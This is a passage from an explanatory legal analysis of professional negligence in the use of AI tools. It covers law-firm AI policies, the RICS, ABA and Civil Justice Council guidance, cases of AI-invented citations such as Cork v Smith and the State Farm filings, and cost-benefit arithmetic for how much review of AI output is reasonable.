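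The refund settled a commercial dispute, so it is not a finding of negligence. The department said the report's recommendations had not changed, which would have made it hard to prove any loss beyond the fee. A contract claim is easier in such a case, because a client that receives careless work has not got the careful research it paid for.

The incident still helps in judging what an organisation should do. References are as easy to look up as court decisions, and the client was going to use the report to assess a system that affects people's benefits. A consultancy also sells its internal review as part of the service. One consultant's failure to check a reference might be an individual lapse, but if a whole set of invented references reached the client, the firm must have missed them in its review or not checked them at all.

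### What separated the firms

Judges seem more lenient towards a firm that had some working system and investigated its failures without waiting for an order. Both Alabama firms had told their lawyers to be careful with AI before anything went wrong, and both then checked other cases for errors. Gordon Rees also accepted responsibility and paid its opponents' costs in full. Buether Joe had banned AI, but there was no sign that it enforced the ban, and Robinson noted that neither Joe nor Kula accepted responsibility for signing documents they had not read.

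The difference has other explanations. Robinson followed Tenth Circuit law, which allows a sanction for an honest but unreasonable failure to check, whereas Hawkins had to find bad faith. If Preston had filed the same motion in Kansas, Gordon Rees might well have shared responsibility for it despite the firm's policy. The managers' roles also differed. Joe had put his own name on the filings, while nothing in Hawkins's opinion suggests that Gordon Rees's management had seen Preston's.

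Money may also have mattered. Gordon Rees could spare a partner to go through 2,700 documents and could pay more than $55,000 without argument, which Seth and his paralegal could not have done. In a negligence case, a court would take some account of cost when deciding which precautions were reasonable. But a sole practitioner can still read the cases cited in a brief, and courts in the sanctions decisions have not held small firms to a lower standard on that.

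These are very few cases to derive a standard from. Two well-documented decisions, both from federal courts in Alabama, spared a firm, and the New York court fined a firm. Other decisions in Charlotin's database may well discuss a firm's policies. None of the judges in *Johnson*, *Jackson Hospital* or *Lexos* had to decide whether a firm had been negligent towards a client, so a court hearing such a claim could find that a policy like Gordon Rees's was reasonable care, or that it was a good start but fell short because nobody enforced it.

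## What professional bodies require and how much it counts in court

A judge deciding whether a firm's AI policy was good enough will want to know what the firm's profession expected. Professional bodies broadly agree that a person remains responsible for work done with AI, but they differ much more on what that person has to do.

Surveyors have the most detailed rules. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) is a Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) standard that has bound RICS members and regulated firms worldwide since 9 March 2026. It applies when an AI output has a material impact on the surveying service, for example when a surveyor relies on an AI summary of documents in a report.

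The ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512, on lawyers' use of AI, in July 2024. The opinion is advisory because each state makes its own binding rules for lawyers, mostly modelled on the ABA's. In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council, a statutory body that reviews the civil courts, consulted in February 2026 on whether lawyers should have to declare their use of AI. Its paper, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), contains only proposals and leaves most questions about using AI well to the professional bodies.

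| | RICS standard | ABA Opinion 512 | Civil Justice Council proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the tool's limits | Basic understanding of how AI systems work and fail | Reasonable understanding of the particular tool | Left to professional bodies |
| Checks before purchase | Written questions to the supplier, and a written assessment of whether AI is the right tool | Vetting of the supplier, chiefly on confidentiality and security | Left to professional bodies |
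| Checking the output | A decision on reliability, or random samples for high volumes | Depends on the tool and the task | Existing duties of accuracy |
| Written records | Register of AI systems, risk register and reliability decisions | No general requirement | Declarations for some evidence |
| Who hears about it | The client, in writing and in advance | The client, in some circumstances | The court, for trial witness statements and expert reports |
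| Who is responsible | A named, qualified surveyor | The lawyer, with managers setting policy | A named lawyer |

### Every output or only a sample

Suppose a surveyor is valuing a leasehold flat for a mortgage lender and uses an AI tool to summarise the 90-page lease. RICS requires a written decision on whether the summary is reliable. The surveyor has to record any assumptions, each area of concern and the reason for it, whether anything could reduce the concern, and whether the summary is fit for its purpose. A named surveyor must prepare or supervise this decision and accept responsibility for using the summary.

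If the firm runs the same tool over 8,000 leases for a housing association, it has to check random samples at regular intervals, because RICS considers it "generally neither necessary nor proportionate" to examine each output of automated or high-volume work. RICS does not define high volume, set a sample size or explain what to do if a sample contains errors. A firm could therefore claim to comply whether it checks ten summaries a year or ten a day.

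RICS still holds the firm accountable for all 8,000 summaries. Negligence law is less strict, because a firm that sampled sensibly could argue that it took reasonable care even if a summary outside the sample was wrong.

The ABA committee did not set a fixed amount of checking either. In its example, a lawyer who needs summaries of many long contracts does not necessarily have to read every contract after testing the tool on a smaller set and finding those summaries accurate. The committee described a test before the main work, whereas RICS requires samples throughout. The difference matters if the supplier changes the underlying model, because a test from March may reveal little about a model introduced in June.

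The committee also suggested that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has used it successfully before. That advice looks risky after *Farris*, where the Sixth Circuit criticised a lawyer for not verifying the output of such a tool.

In English litigation, a lawyer may check a sample of the results of an AI document search but must look up every case cited in the argument based on it. Before trial, each side must search its documents and disclose the relevant ones, which can mean sorting hundreds of thousands of files. The Civil Justice Council notes that people are needed to test and validate an AI system for this work, but that the parties can then let it finish on its own. The council knew of no dispute about this in which a judge had needed to intervene.

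### What to ask before buying

RICS requires firms to put at least six subjects to a supplier in writing before buying a system that will materially affect their work:

- its environmental impact
- who was involved in developing it
- its compliance with data and confidentiality laws
- permissions for using data about individuals
- the accuracy, relevance and diversity of the training data
- the extent of the supplier's liability

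Measured error rates are missing from this list. A firm could ask all the required questions about a lease-reading tool and still not know how often it misses a rent clause. The firm must also record how far anyone has tested the tool for fitness for purpose, but the wording seems to let it record that nobody has. A separate rule requires firms to use the information available to assess the risk of wrong output, which only partly makes up for the missing error rates. If the supplier refuses to answer, the firm must enter the missing information as a risk in its register, but it can still buy the tool.

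The UKJT drafters are more demanding about testing. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, they expect a professional to ensure that the system has been tested enough to show it is suitable for the task. They consider due diligence particularly important if the system is new or its supplier is untested. The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers in England and Wales, says only that barristers should be able to procure and manage AI competently and efficiently.

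### Telling clients and courts

Before using AI, surveyors must tell clients in writing when and for what purpose they will use it. Their terms of engagement must also explain how a client can challenge its use or seek redress, and whether the client can opt out. The ABA committee told American lawyers to answer honestly if a client asks about AI, and to consult the client if AI output will influence a significant decision in the case. Lawyers also need informed consent before entering a client's confidential information into many of the tools that learn from user input. A standard paragraph in the engagement letter is not enough to obtain that consent.

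The UKJT drafters expect English professionals to be able to explain to clients, at least in broad terms, how the AI works. Simmons & Simmons' *AI x Dispute Resolution* recommends early, plain-language written disclosure as the safest approach in many cases. But silence about AI does not by itself make a valuation wrong. A lender suing over a wrong valuation would need to show that it would have acted differently if it had known about the AI, such as by insisting that a person read the lease.

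Courts disagree about whether lawyers need to tell them when they use AI. The Civil Justice Council saw no need for a new declaration on pleadings or written arguments if a named lawyer takes professional responsibility for them. It reasoned that AI was becoming part of ordinary legal software, so lawyers would struggle to decide what to declare, and judges would face more questions and delay. It also worried that naming the AI tool could suggest that responsibility had shifted from the lawyer to the tool.

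The council treated evidence differently. It proposed that lawyers declare that nobody had used AI to generate or even rephrase the content of a trial witness statement, because English rules generally require the statement to be in the witness's own words. Expert witnesses could use AI but would have to identify the tool and explain what they used it for.

Some American courts already require more than the English proposals, under which a lawyer could file a written argument without disclosing the use of AI. Lawyers in the Northern District of Texas must disclose on the first page of a brief that they used generative AI to prepare it, although the Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from that court, dropped its own proposed rule. A magistrate judge in Pennsylvania also requires lawyers to name the tool, identify the passages it generated, and certify that someone has verified every citation.

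Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* reports a strong consensus against new rules for lawyers' drafting among those consulted. The Civil Justice Council was still considering safeguards for witness statements and favoured "proportionate transparency" from experts. Its project page, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, listed no final report in early December 2026.

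### How the UKJT drafters describe careless use

The UKJT Legal Statement tries to predict when an English court would find a professional's use of AI negligent.

Using AI for the wrong task can be careless even if the tool works well. A general-purpose chatbot might be fine for polishing a surveyor's report but a poor choice for estimating the strength of a wall. The surveyor may also choose the wrong model for a task that suits AI, a failing that Stevens & Bolton include in their summary of the Statement. A model trained mostly on American leases, for example, could overlook English rules on ground rent.

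The drafters think that a professional who fails to oversee the system's outputs "is likely to be found negligent", and that oversight may require the professional to identify and deal with errors and bias. According to Vandercruyssen and Drawbell's *The evolving standard*, the consultation draft gave the example of a barrister who does not review incorrect AI-generated submissions. Mills & Reeve note that the final text puts more emphasis than the draft on due diligence, validation and compliance with changing professional standards. The drafters also think that a solicitor who puts a client's secrets into an insecure system is "highly likely" to be in breach, whether or not the system's answer is correct.

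The UKJT drafters' list closely resembles the RICS standard for surveyors, but the two bodies did not reach their conclusions entirely independently. Matthew Lavy KC, who led the UKJT drafting team, also sat on the working group for the RICS standard.

### What a breach of the guidance proves

In English law, failing to follow professional guidance is evidence of negligence and following it is evidence of care, but neither is conclusive. In *Lloyd Cheyham v Littlejohn*, a 1980s claim against auditors, Mr Justice Woolf held that accounting standards were very strong evidence of the proper standard, so a court would treat a departure from them as a breach of duty unless the accountant could justify it.

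RICS similarly tells members that a judge is likely to take its standards into account. Most of its AI standard uses the word "must", which RICS reserves for mandatory requirements. A claimant can argue that breaking a mandatory rule is stronger evidence of carelessness than ignoring a recommendation.

The rule also has to be relevant to the loss. Suppose the AI summary of the lease omitted a clause that doubles the ground rent every ten years, so the surveyor valued the flat at £400,000 when it was worth £330,000, and the lender lost money when the borrower defaulted. If nobody decided whether the summary was reliable, the lender has good evidence of negligence. If the firm had only forgotten to ask the supplier about the tool's environmental impact, it would have broken the same standard, but that breach would not help prove the valuation was careless.

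Compliance can also fail as a defence. The surveyor might complete every heading of the written decision and conclude that the summary was reliable without opening the lease. A court could still ask why the surveyor had not spent a few minutes reading the rent clause. Vandercruyssen and Drawbell point out that under *Bolitho* even a professional consensus has to be logical.

Timing also affects how much weight guidance carries. A surveyor who made the valuation in January 2026 had not broken the standard, because it was not yet in force. But RICS had published it in September 2025, so the lender could still use it to show that surveyors already knew about the risk.

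American law is less uniform. Under the ABA's Model Rules, breaking a rule should not itself allow a client to sue or create a presumption of breach, but it may be evidence that the lawyer fell below the applicable standard. States differ on how far juries can consider such evidence. Washington's highest court held in *Hizey v. Carpenter* (1992) that a jury in a malpractice case must not hear about the ethics rules, although an expert may base an opinion on them. An ABA opinion interpreting those rules is even further from being a binding standard of care.

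### Cork v Smith

*Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Judge Mullen, 2026) is the most detailed English account of lawyers ignoring this kind of guidance. The law firm Pinsent Masons had applied to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases because he was moving to another firm. The draft order would also have released him from liability as a liquidator. On 20 March 2026 the court asked what power it had to do that.

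A recently qualified solicitor ("Lawyer A" in the judgment) put the question to an AI program the firm was piloting. The program generated a fictitious text of rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules, which included an express power of release. The real rule deals with who may apply when one of the outgoing office-holders is an administrator.

The program also generated several warnings to check the wording on the government's legislation website. The last appeared at 2.42 pm on 30 March, and at 2.51 pm Lawyer A sent the court a letter containing the invented rule. Lawyer A had removed the quotation marks, but the letter still introduced the text with "which provides as follows".

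Two senior lawyers had approved the letter. The partner did not check the rule before replying that the letter was "good to go". The senior associate gave it only a cursory review because the partner had already seen it. Neither knew that Lawyer A had used AI, and the associate said she had not known about AI hallucinations at the time.

When the judge could not find the rule, the firm sent a second misleading letter, which Lawyer A had also drafted with AI. It described the invented text as a "summary conclusion" drawn from several real provisions. Mullen found no such reasoning in the 59 pages of chat transcripts. He wrote that a full explanation and an apology at that stage might have ended the matter.

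In *Cork v Smith*, Mullen had to decide only what action to take against the lawyers, not whether they had been negligent. He made no final findings of fact. Nobody had cross-examined the witnesses, and Lawyer A had not given a statement. He publicly admonished the firm and the two senior lawyers, and left the investigation to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), to which the firm had already referred itself. He chose not to pursue contempt against Lawyer A. The clients obtained the substance of their order through new solicitors, and Pinsent Masons agreed to pay their extra costs.

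The judgment shows how an English judge uses guidance. Mullen held that all three lawyers should have known the dangers of using AI for legal research, and cited the regulators' guidance and the firm's policy, which warned about hallucinations and required a qualified person to check AI-assisted work. The same reasoning would help a claimant prove foreseeability in a negligence claim. Mullen did not use the guidance to decide how much checking is enough, because checking one rule on a free website was obviously necessary.

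In the Law Gazette, Cécile Perrault presents the case as an early sign that courts will apply existing professional duties to AI rather than create a separate standard of care. That is a fair reading, although a disciplinary judgment cannot settle the question. Gatehouse Chambers' *The ghost in the machine* goes further, arguing that a partner's failure to verify a junior's AI-generated submission will "almost certainly" breach the standard of care. That may well be right if the partner misses an invented rule, but it is much less certain if the partner checks every citation and misses a subtle flaw in the argument.

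The case also casts some doubt on using a named lawyer as the main safeguard. A qualified solicitor wrote the letter and two others approved it, but none of them checked the rule. A written decision of the kind RICS requires might have helped, because Lawyer A would have had to record that the program could not confirm the text.

### Is the guidance specific enough?

Most other guidance is less specific than the surveyors' standard. The SRA's code requires solicitors to provide a competent service and makes them accountable for work that others do on their behalf, but these duties apply to all their work. Clyde & Co interpret the UKJT Statement as requiring clinicians to understand the AI tool and use their own judgement, with *Bolam* still setting the standard. Neither specifies how many outputs a solicitor or clinician should check.

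Cross (2026) reports in *Clearer guidance needed on AI harms* that the chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, called in March 2026 for clearer guidance on how professional standards will develop as AI tools spread. Even the RICS standard attracts the same criticism. Ward (2026) acknowledges in *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies*, an article in RICS's own construction journal, that the standard sets requirements "without technical detail". RICS plans to review it regularly as the technology changes. There is a good reason to leave out some of the detail, because a sample size chosen for the tools of 2026 could be wasteful or dangerously small two years later.

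Courts also use evidence other than professional guidance to decide what the standard of care requires. In an English professional negligence trial, each side normally calls an expert from the defendant's profession to explain what competent colleagues would have done. Judges can also set precise requirements for their own proceedings. In *Elden v HMRC* (2026), a tax tribunal imposed enhanced verification requirements after receiving inaccurate AI-generated case summaries, according to Hill Dickinson's *Professional negligence* (2026).

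Expert evidence is most useful when an expert can describe an established practice, and many uses of AI don't have one. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates UK auditors, reported that the largest audit firms were not formally measuring how AI and other automated tools affected the quality of their audits. An expert from one of those firms could describe its procedures but might have little evidence that they worked.

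AI can also mislead expert witnesses. The Civil Justice Council cites a survey in which 20 per cent of 525 expert witnesses had used AI in their expert work, and an American case in which an expert drafted a report with AI and accidentally submitted false information. A judge hearing a claim about unchecked AI output may therefore need to ask how the expert witnesses checked any AI output they used.

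Perrault expects future negligence claims to concern errors less obvious than invented cases, such as a summary that omits an important qualification. The guidance helps least with those errors. A judge needs little expert help to decide that a lawyer should have looked up a rule, but an omission from a long summary can't be checked as quickly. Finding it may require reading the whole document, which the firm bought the tool to avoid.

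## How much checking is reasonable

Negligence law requires only reasonable care, so a surveyor who uses an AI summary of a 90-page lease does not always have to read the whole lease, even though doing so would reveal what the summary left out. *When is it negligent for a professional to use or ignore AI?* (2026), a guide by the English law firm Cripps, says that professionals must be able to supervise AI output and must verify it independently "where appropriate", and that blind reliance is unlikely to be defensible.

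The Hand formula, B < P × L, is one way to decide when checking is appropriate. It compares the cost of a check (B) with the expected loss it would prevent (P × L). All the figures in the two examples below are assumptions chosen to illustrate the arithmetic.

### A brief with 40 citations

Suppose a lawyer uses AI to draft a brief with 40 citations, each with a 2 per cent chance of being false. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are genuine is 0.98 to the power of 40, or about 45 per cent, so the chance of at least one false citation is about 55 per cent. If a brief with any false citation costs the client $10,000 in wasted fees and repairs, the expected loss is about $5,500.

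Looking up a citation takes a lawyer five minutes. At $200 an hour, checking all 40 citations costs about $667, so the lawyer should do it.

Checking every citation can save money overall even if some of the checks are wasteful, so the last check needs its own comparison. A lawyer who has verified 39 citations still faces a 2 per cent chance that the fortieth will cost the client $10,000, an expected loss of $200. Looking it up costs about $17. Checking all 40 would cost more than it saved only if the error rate fell below about one false citation in 580.

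A lawyer does not need the calculation for a court filing, because judges expect lawyers to look up every citation. It matters more for a memo to a client or a consultant's report, where no court rule applies.

### A retailer's 10,000 chats

If a retailer's chatbot holds 10,000 conversations a day and makes a mistake in 0.5 per cent of them, the retailer can expect 50 mistakes a day. At an average of $40 each, those mistakes would cost customers $2,000. If employees paid $30 an hour took two minutes to read each conversation, reading them all would cost the retailer $10,000 a day. Even if they caught every mistake, the checking would cost five times as much as the losses it prevented.

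The reasonable amount of checking changes if the loss is concentrated in a few kinds of chat. A customer who is told the wrong opening hours wastes a trip, but one who is wrongly told that a sofa is returnable may lose the price of the sofa. Chats about refunds might, for example, make up 5 per cent of all chats but account for 80 per cent of the loss.

| Chats reviewed each day | Cost of review | Most loss it could prevent |
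|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| The 500 about refunds | $500 | $1,600 |
| The other 9,500 | $9,500 | $400 |
| 500 picked at random | $500 | $100 |

Reviewing the refund chats passes the test even if staff catch only a third of the mistakes. Spending the same effort on random chats does not prevent enough loss to pass, although random samples are useful for measuring the error rate.

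The review also has to happen before the customer buys the sofa, so reading the chat a week later is too late. The retailer could hold refund answers until someone approves them, but it may have a cheaper option, such as making the chatbot show the written refund policy whenever a customer asks about returns. A court would consider that option too. In Hamm, the clinic fixed its chatbot with an instruction and a word filter, without anyone having to read its conversations.

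### Measured error rates

The best-known measurements of legal AI tools are now mostly of historical interest. *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh and colleagues, which the Sixth Circuit cited in *Farris*, tested the commercial research products of 2024. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), those products hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of queries, and an earlier study found a rate of at least 58 per cent for general-purpose models.

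More recent figures show that 2 per cent is a plausible rate for invented citations, but that the rate can be much higher. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight ChatGPT models and looked up the more than 8,000 citations the models produced. About 25 per cent were false in the earliest models and 1.23 per cent in the best version from mid-2024, but the rate rose to 6.57 per cent in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. A brief with 40 citations would have a 39 per cent chance of containing at least one false citation at the mid-2024 rate and a 93 per cent chance at the GPT-5.1 rate, so the lawyer should check all 40 in either case.

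These rates are minimums, because the researchers counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or had the wrong name. They counted a real case as correct even if it was cited for something it never decided. But all eight models were defaults in the free version of ChatGPT, and newer or paid tools may do better.

Suppliers can also make an error rate look low by choosing what to count. For *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) built eight systems that search a set of legal texts before answering, and tested them on EU data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. One system combined GPT-5 with a keyword search. On the data protection questions, only 1.5 per cent of its claims lacked support in the source text. But its answers contained 18 claims on average, and 20 per cent of the answers included at least one unsupported claim.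 A supplier could truthfully advertise either figure, but a buyer who relies on whole answers needs the second.

Across all eight systems, between 8 and 48 per cent of answers contained an unsupported claim. The 8 per cent figure, from the civil code questions, is somewhat doubtful because a stricter count for the same system on those questions gave 17 per cent, when it should have given a lower figure.

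A tool's record on one task may be a poor guide to its reliability on another. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), 66.9 per cent of the models' references to court decisions were false, compared with 14.8 per cent of their references to legislation. A firm that has used a tool to look up statutes for a year without trouble has therefore learned very little about whether it can trust the tool on cases.

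### What human reviewers miss

Both worked examples assume that a person who looks at a mistake will notice it, but people often don't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the suggestions contained deliberate errors in three cases. This group scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT.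 If the first group did as well as the others on the three cases with sound advice, the bad advice lowered its scores on the other three by roughly 24 percentage points.

Doctors also miss errors when their only task is to approve a draft. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, Biro and colleagues (2025) showed 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-written replies, and four of the replies contained errors. Epocrates reports that the doctors sent 35 to 45 per cent of the wrong replies unedited, and that 75 per cent of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

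Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI output. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent and the least experienced readers' from 80 to 20. The retailer's reviewers would see about 199 good chats for every bad one, a much longer run than the ten correct suggestions used to build the radiologists' trust.

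*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker where experts did their usual work. Human review can also be very effective. A review of AI-written clinical notes, *For the record*, reports that it cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent.

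A clinician correcting a dictated note can compare it with what they heard the patient say, but a clerk approving a chatbot's answer about a load rating has nothing to compare it with unless they open the manual. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as independent verification gets harder. Reviewers are therefore probably least reliable when output is hard to verify, which is also when an organisation most needs them.

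This weakens the common defence that an employee approved every output. A log of approvals doesn't prove that the employee checked for mistakes. To show that the review worked, the company could plant known mistakes among the chats and count how many its staff catch. The retailer's refund review must catch about 31 per cent of mistakes to justify its cost, and a few weeks of planted errors would show whether it does.

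Reviewers can also do harm by rejecting good output. Medical Economics reports that highly trained experts are especially prone to overriding algorithmic advice, even after hearing that it is more accurate than they are. It cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. An employer that tells staff to be sceptical may find that they accept fewer errors but reject more correct output. Staff who compare the output with a reliable source are less likely to make either mistake.

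Carefully reviewing AI output may take longer than doing the job without AI. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their doctors. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would have spent writing the replies. An organisation in that position should not skip the review to save time, since it can write the replies itself.

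### Omissions

When AI output omits something, the reviewer has nothing to look up. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on when lawyers should rely on AI, argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do.

That goes slightly too far, because a surveyor knows that nearly every long lease has a rent clause and can turn straight to it, even if the summary omits it. By checking the lease against a short list of terms that always matter, the surveyor would find the doubling ground rent from the earlier valuation in a few minutes, but would not find an unusual clause that nobody thought to list.

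Whether a lender should read the whole lease or rely on the AI summary depends on the stakes. Suppose a full reading takes three hours at £80 an hour, or £240, and an overlooked clause could cost the lender £70,000. The reading is worth its cost if the chance that the summary omits something that leads to such a loss is more than about 1 in 290. It would be rash to assume a lower risk for a tool nobody has tested on leases.

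### What a random sample can show

A firm can estimate the risk of error by sampling. If it checks 300 summaries against their leases, chosen at random from 8,000, and finds no errors, it can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 summary in 100 is wrong, provided its reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, it can be equally confident only that fewer than 2 in 100 are wrong.

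*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* shows how a health service might check a sample of AI output. In summer 2024, 31 physicians used an AI tool that listened to appointments and drafted 7,545 notes. They evaluated 356 of the notes, about 5 per cent, for four kinds of error, and scored each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it. The severity scores matter because a simple count of errors would give the same weight to a misspelt street name and a missing allergy.

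*From Process to Evidence* objects to applying statistics to AI-written text at all. Lawyers who sort documents with software can measure how many of the relevant ones it found, because the set is fixed. Each generated document is a separate piece of writing, so a judgment about one does not carry over to the next. This is convincing for briefs, which each make a different argument, but less so for 8,000 summaries that the same tool wrote from the same instructions, because the firm can count the wrong ones.

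Sampling often misses rare faults. If one chat in 10,000 contains dangerous advice, a sample of 300 will miss it 97 per cent of the time. A pharmacy whose chatbot discusses doses would do better to have staff review every answer about doses, or to stop the chatbot from giving them.

### Letting another AI do the checking

An AI system could read 10,000 chats for much less than $10,000. But a second model's opinion is not an independent source, so the model has to look things up.

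In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), one Claude model reviewed another's drafts. It caught none of 25 defective drafts with no lookups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. In another experiment, the researchers told the model that 3 per cent of drafts were defective when the true figure was 30 per cent, and it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. A company that tells its checking system the drafts are usually fine may be weakening its own precaution.

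Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and gave several models access to a free case database and the web. They report that GPT-5 found 84 per cent of the planted errors, including 95 per cent of the altered quotations but only 53 per cent of the wrong page references. Only 41 per cent of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code, an AI agent running Opus 4.8, was right about 76 per cent of the passages it flagged but found only 63 per cent of the errors. Half of the excerpts contained an error, so an even larger share of the flags would be false alarms in an ordinary brief, where errors are rarer.

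For the lawyer with 40 citations, a false alarm matters little because it takes only five minutes to look up. A missed false citation matters much more. If a checker catches 84 per cent of the false citations, the chance that at least one survives falls from 55 to about 12 per cent, and the expected loss falls to about $1,200. That is still more than the $667 it would cost to look up all 40 by hand. A checker that caught more than about 91 per cent would bring the expected loss below $667, at least outside court. GPT-5's rate in 2025 was not far from this, so the negligence standard for an internal memo could soon permit a lawyer to read only the citations that the checker flags.

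Several AI checkers together catch more errors than one. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through a range of AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but together they found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would also add up as an organisation adds systems.

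The source used for checking can also be wrong, though rarely. After Judge Castel attached one of ChatGPT's invented opinions to an order in *Mata*, Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, both added its full text. UNC Law Library recalls that the text was gone within a few days. Until then, checking only that the case was in one of these databases would not have exposed it as fake.

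### The State Farm filings

Some users skip the check because they think the tool has already done it. Fa'alagilagi Meni-Siliga sued her contractor, the insurer State Farm and others after a fire and a failed rebuilding left her home uninhabitable. State Farm's outside lawyers filed motions citing cases that her lawyers could not find. One of the State Farm lawyers, Jacquelene Robinson, confirmed that seven citations across eight filings referred to cases that did not exist, according to LAist's *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit*.

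Robinson had used Irys, an AI tool for lawyers, mistakenly believing that it was tied to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations internally. Brinsa notes in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* that the current Irys documentation describes citation checking as a separate function, and that the company advertises the product as needing no Westlaw subscription. He adds that this does not establish which features she had at the time.

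A Los Angeles judge ordered an attorney for State Farm to pay $999.99. According to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*, a $1,000 sanction would have required a notice to the State Bar of California.

In many settings it is reasonable to rely on an automatic check, just as people rely on a spreadsheet's totals without recalculating them by hand. But the user needs to know that the check exists, that it is switched on and what it covers. A user could have tested Irys in a minute by typing in an invented case and seeing whether the tool flagged it. When the burden of testing a supposed safeguard is that small, failing to do so is hard to defend in any business.

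A real connection to Westlaw would not have been enough either. *Commit or Abstain?* mentions an October 2026 federal case in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. It also reports that the State Bar of California has proposed a rule expressly requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate.

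State Farm had hired a law firm, which is normally a reasonable way to get legal work done properly. Its spokesperson told reporters that the company expects outside lawyers to confirm the accuracy of all filings, but did not answer when asked whether it asks about their AI policies before hiring them. A large insurer could easily add that question to its hiring process.

### Stakes and reversibility

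The same error rate can justify very different amounts of checking, depending on how much harm an error would do. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951), an English council did not give goggles to one of its garage workers, although it knew he had only one good eye. A chip of metal blinded him in that eye. The House of Lords held the council liable because losing an eye would leave him completely blind, while a colleague would still be able to see with the other. Similarly, a company that knows its chatbot serves people with more to lose, such as patients or people facing eviction, must take more care.

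If a mistake is easy to undo, L is smaller. The payroll company can repay an underpaid worker with interest, although the worker may already have missed the rent. The company cannot recall an email that disclosed the worker's medical history. Organisations can also make mistakes easier to undo, which may be cheaper than preventing them. If the retailer gives customers an easy way to complain and honours what its chatbot told them, most of the $40 losses disappear without anybody reading the chats in advance.

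### Rights and the customer's $400

Many people dislike this kind of reasoning. Cripps quotes the philosopher and neuroscientist Iain McGilchrist, who says that morality "cannot be reduced to calculation". In the retailer's example, the company saves $9,500 a day by not reading the ordinary chats, and its customers lose $400 a day as a result. The formula compares the two sums as if they belonged to the same person, but the customers did not agree to the trade and get none of the saving unless it reaches them through lower prices.

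This is a good argument for compensating the customers but a weaker one for reading the chats, because paying them $400 would make them whole, while reading the chats would cost $9,500 to achieve the same result. Negligence law does not make a careful company pay, so some customers will bear a loss that seems unfair. They may have a claim in contract or, in England, under the Misrepresentation Act.

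Weighing the cost of checks against the average cost of a mistake is harder to justify when money cannot repair the harm. If an AI system wrongly flags a tenant as violent, the average does not reflect the harm to that tenant. Courts do not have to follow the calculation, and they can decide that a modest saving does not justify exposing someone to serious injury. Other laws set limits that do not depend on cost. EU data protection law, for example, restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, and a company cannot defend unlawful discrimination by showing that checks were expensive.

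### Unknown numbers

The other common complaint is that nobody knows P or L. Hand made a similar point two years after *Carroll Towing*, in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), where he wrote that the burden of care is the only factor that can ever be estimated as a quantity, and that often even it can't be.

However, a court can often reach a confident answer from rough figures. The lawyer should check all 40 citations whether the error rate is 1 per cent or 7, and whether a false citation costs $2,000 or $50,000. Reading every chat would be worthwhile for the retailer only if its chatbot made five times as many mistakes, or if each mistake cost five times as much.

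A company can also measure its own error rate. It would cost the retailer only $300 to read 300 random chats and find out whether the rate is nearer 0.5 per cent or 5 per cent. If the retailer has run the chatbot for a year without checking, a judge is unlikely to give much weight to the argument that nobody knew how often the chatbot was wrong.

The objection is strongest where the harm is rare and severe, because its probability is hardest to measure there. A few hundred chats are too few to establish that a pharmacy's chatbot will recommend a fatal dose less than once in a million conversations. The pharmacy would have to justify its precautions by showing which errors they make impossible, since an estimate of P, the probability of harm, would be weak support.

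## When failing to use AI is negligent

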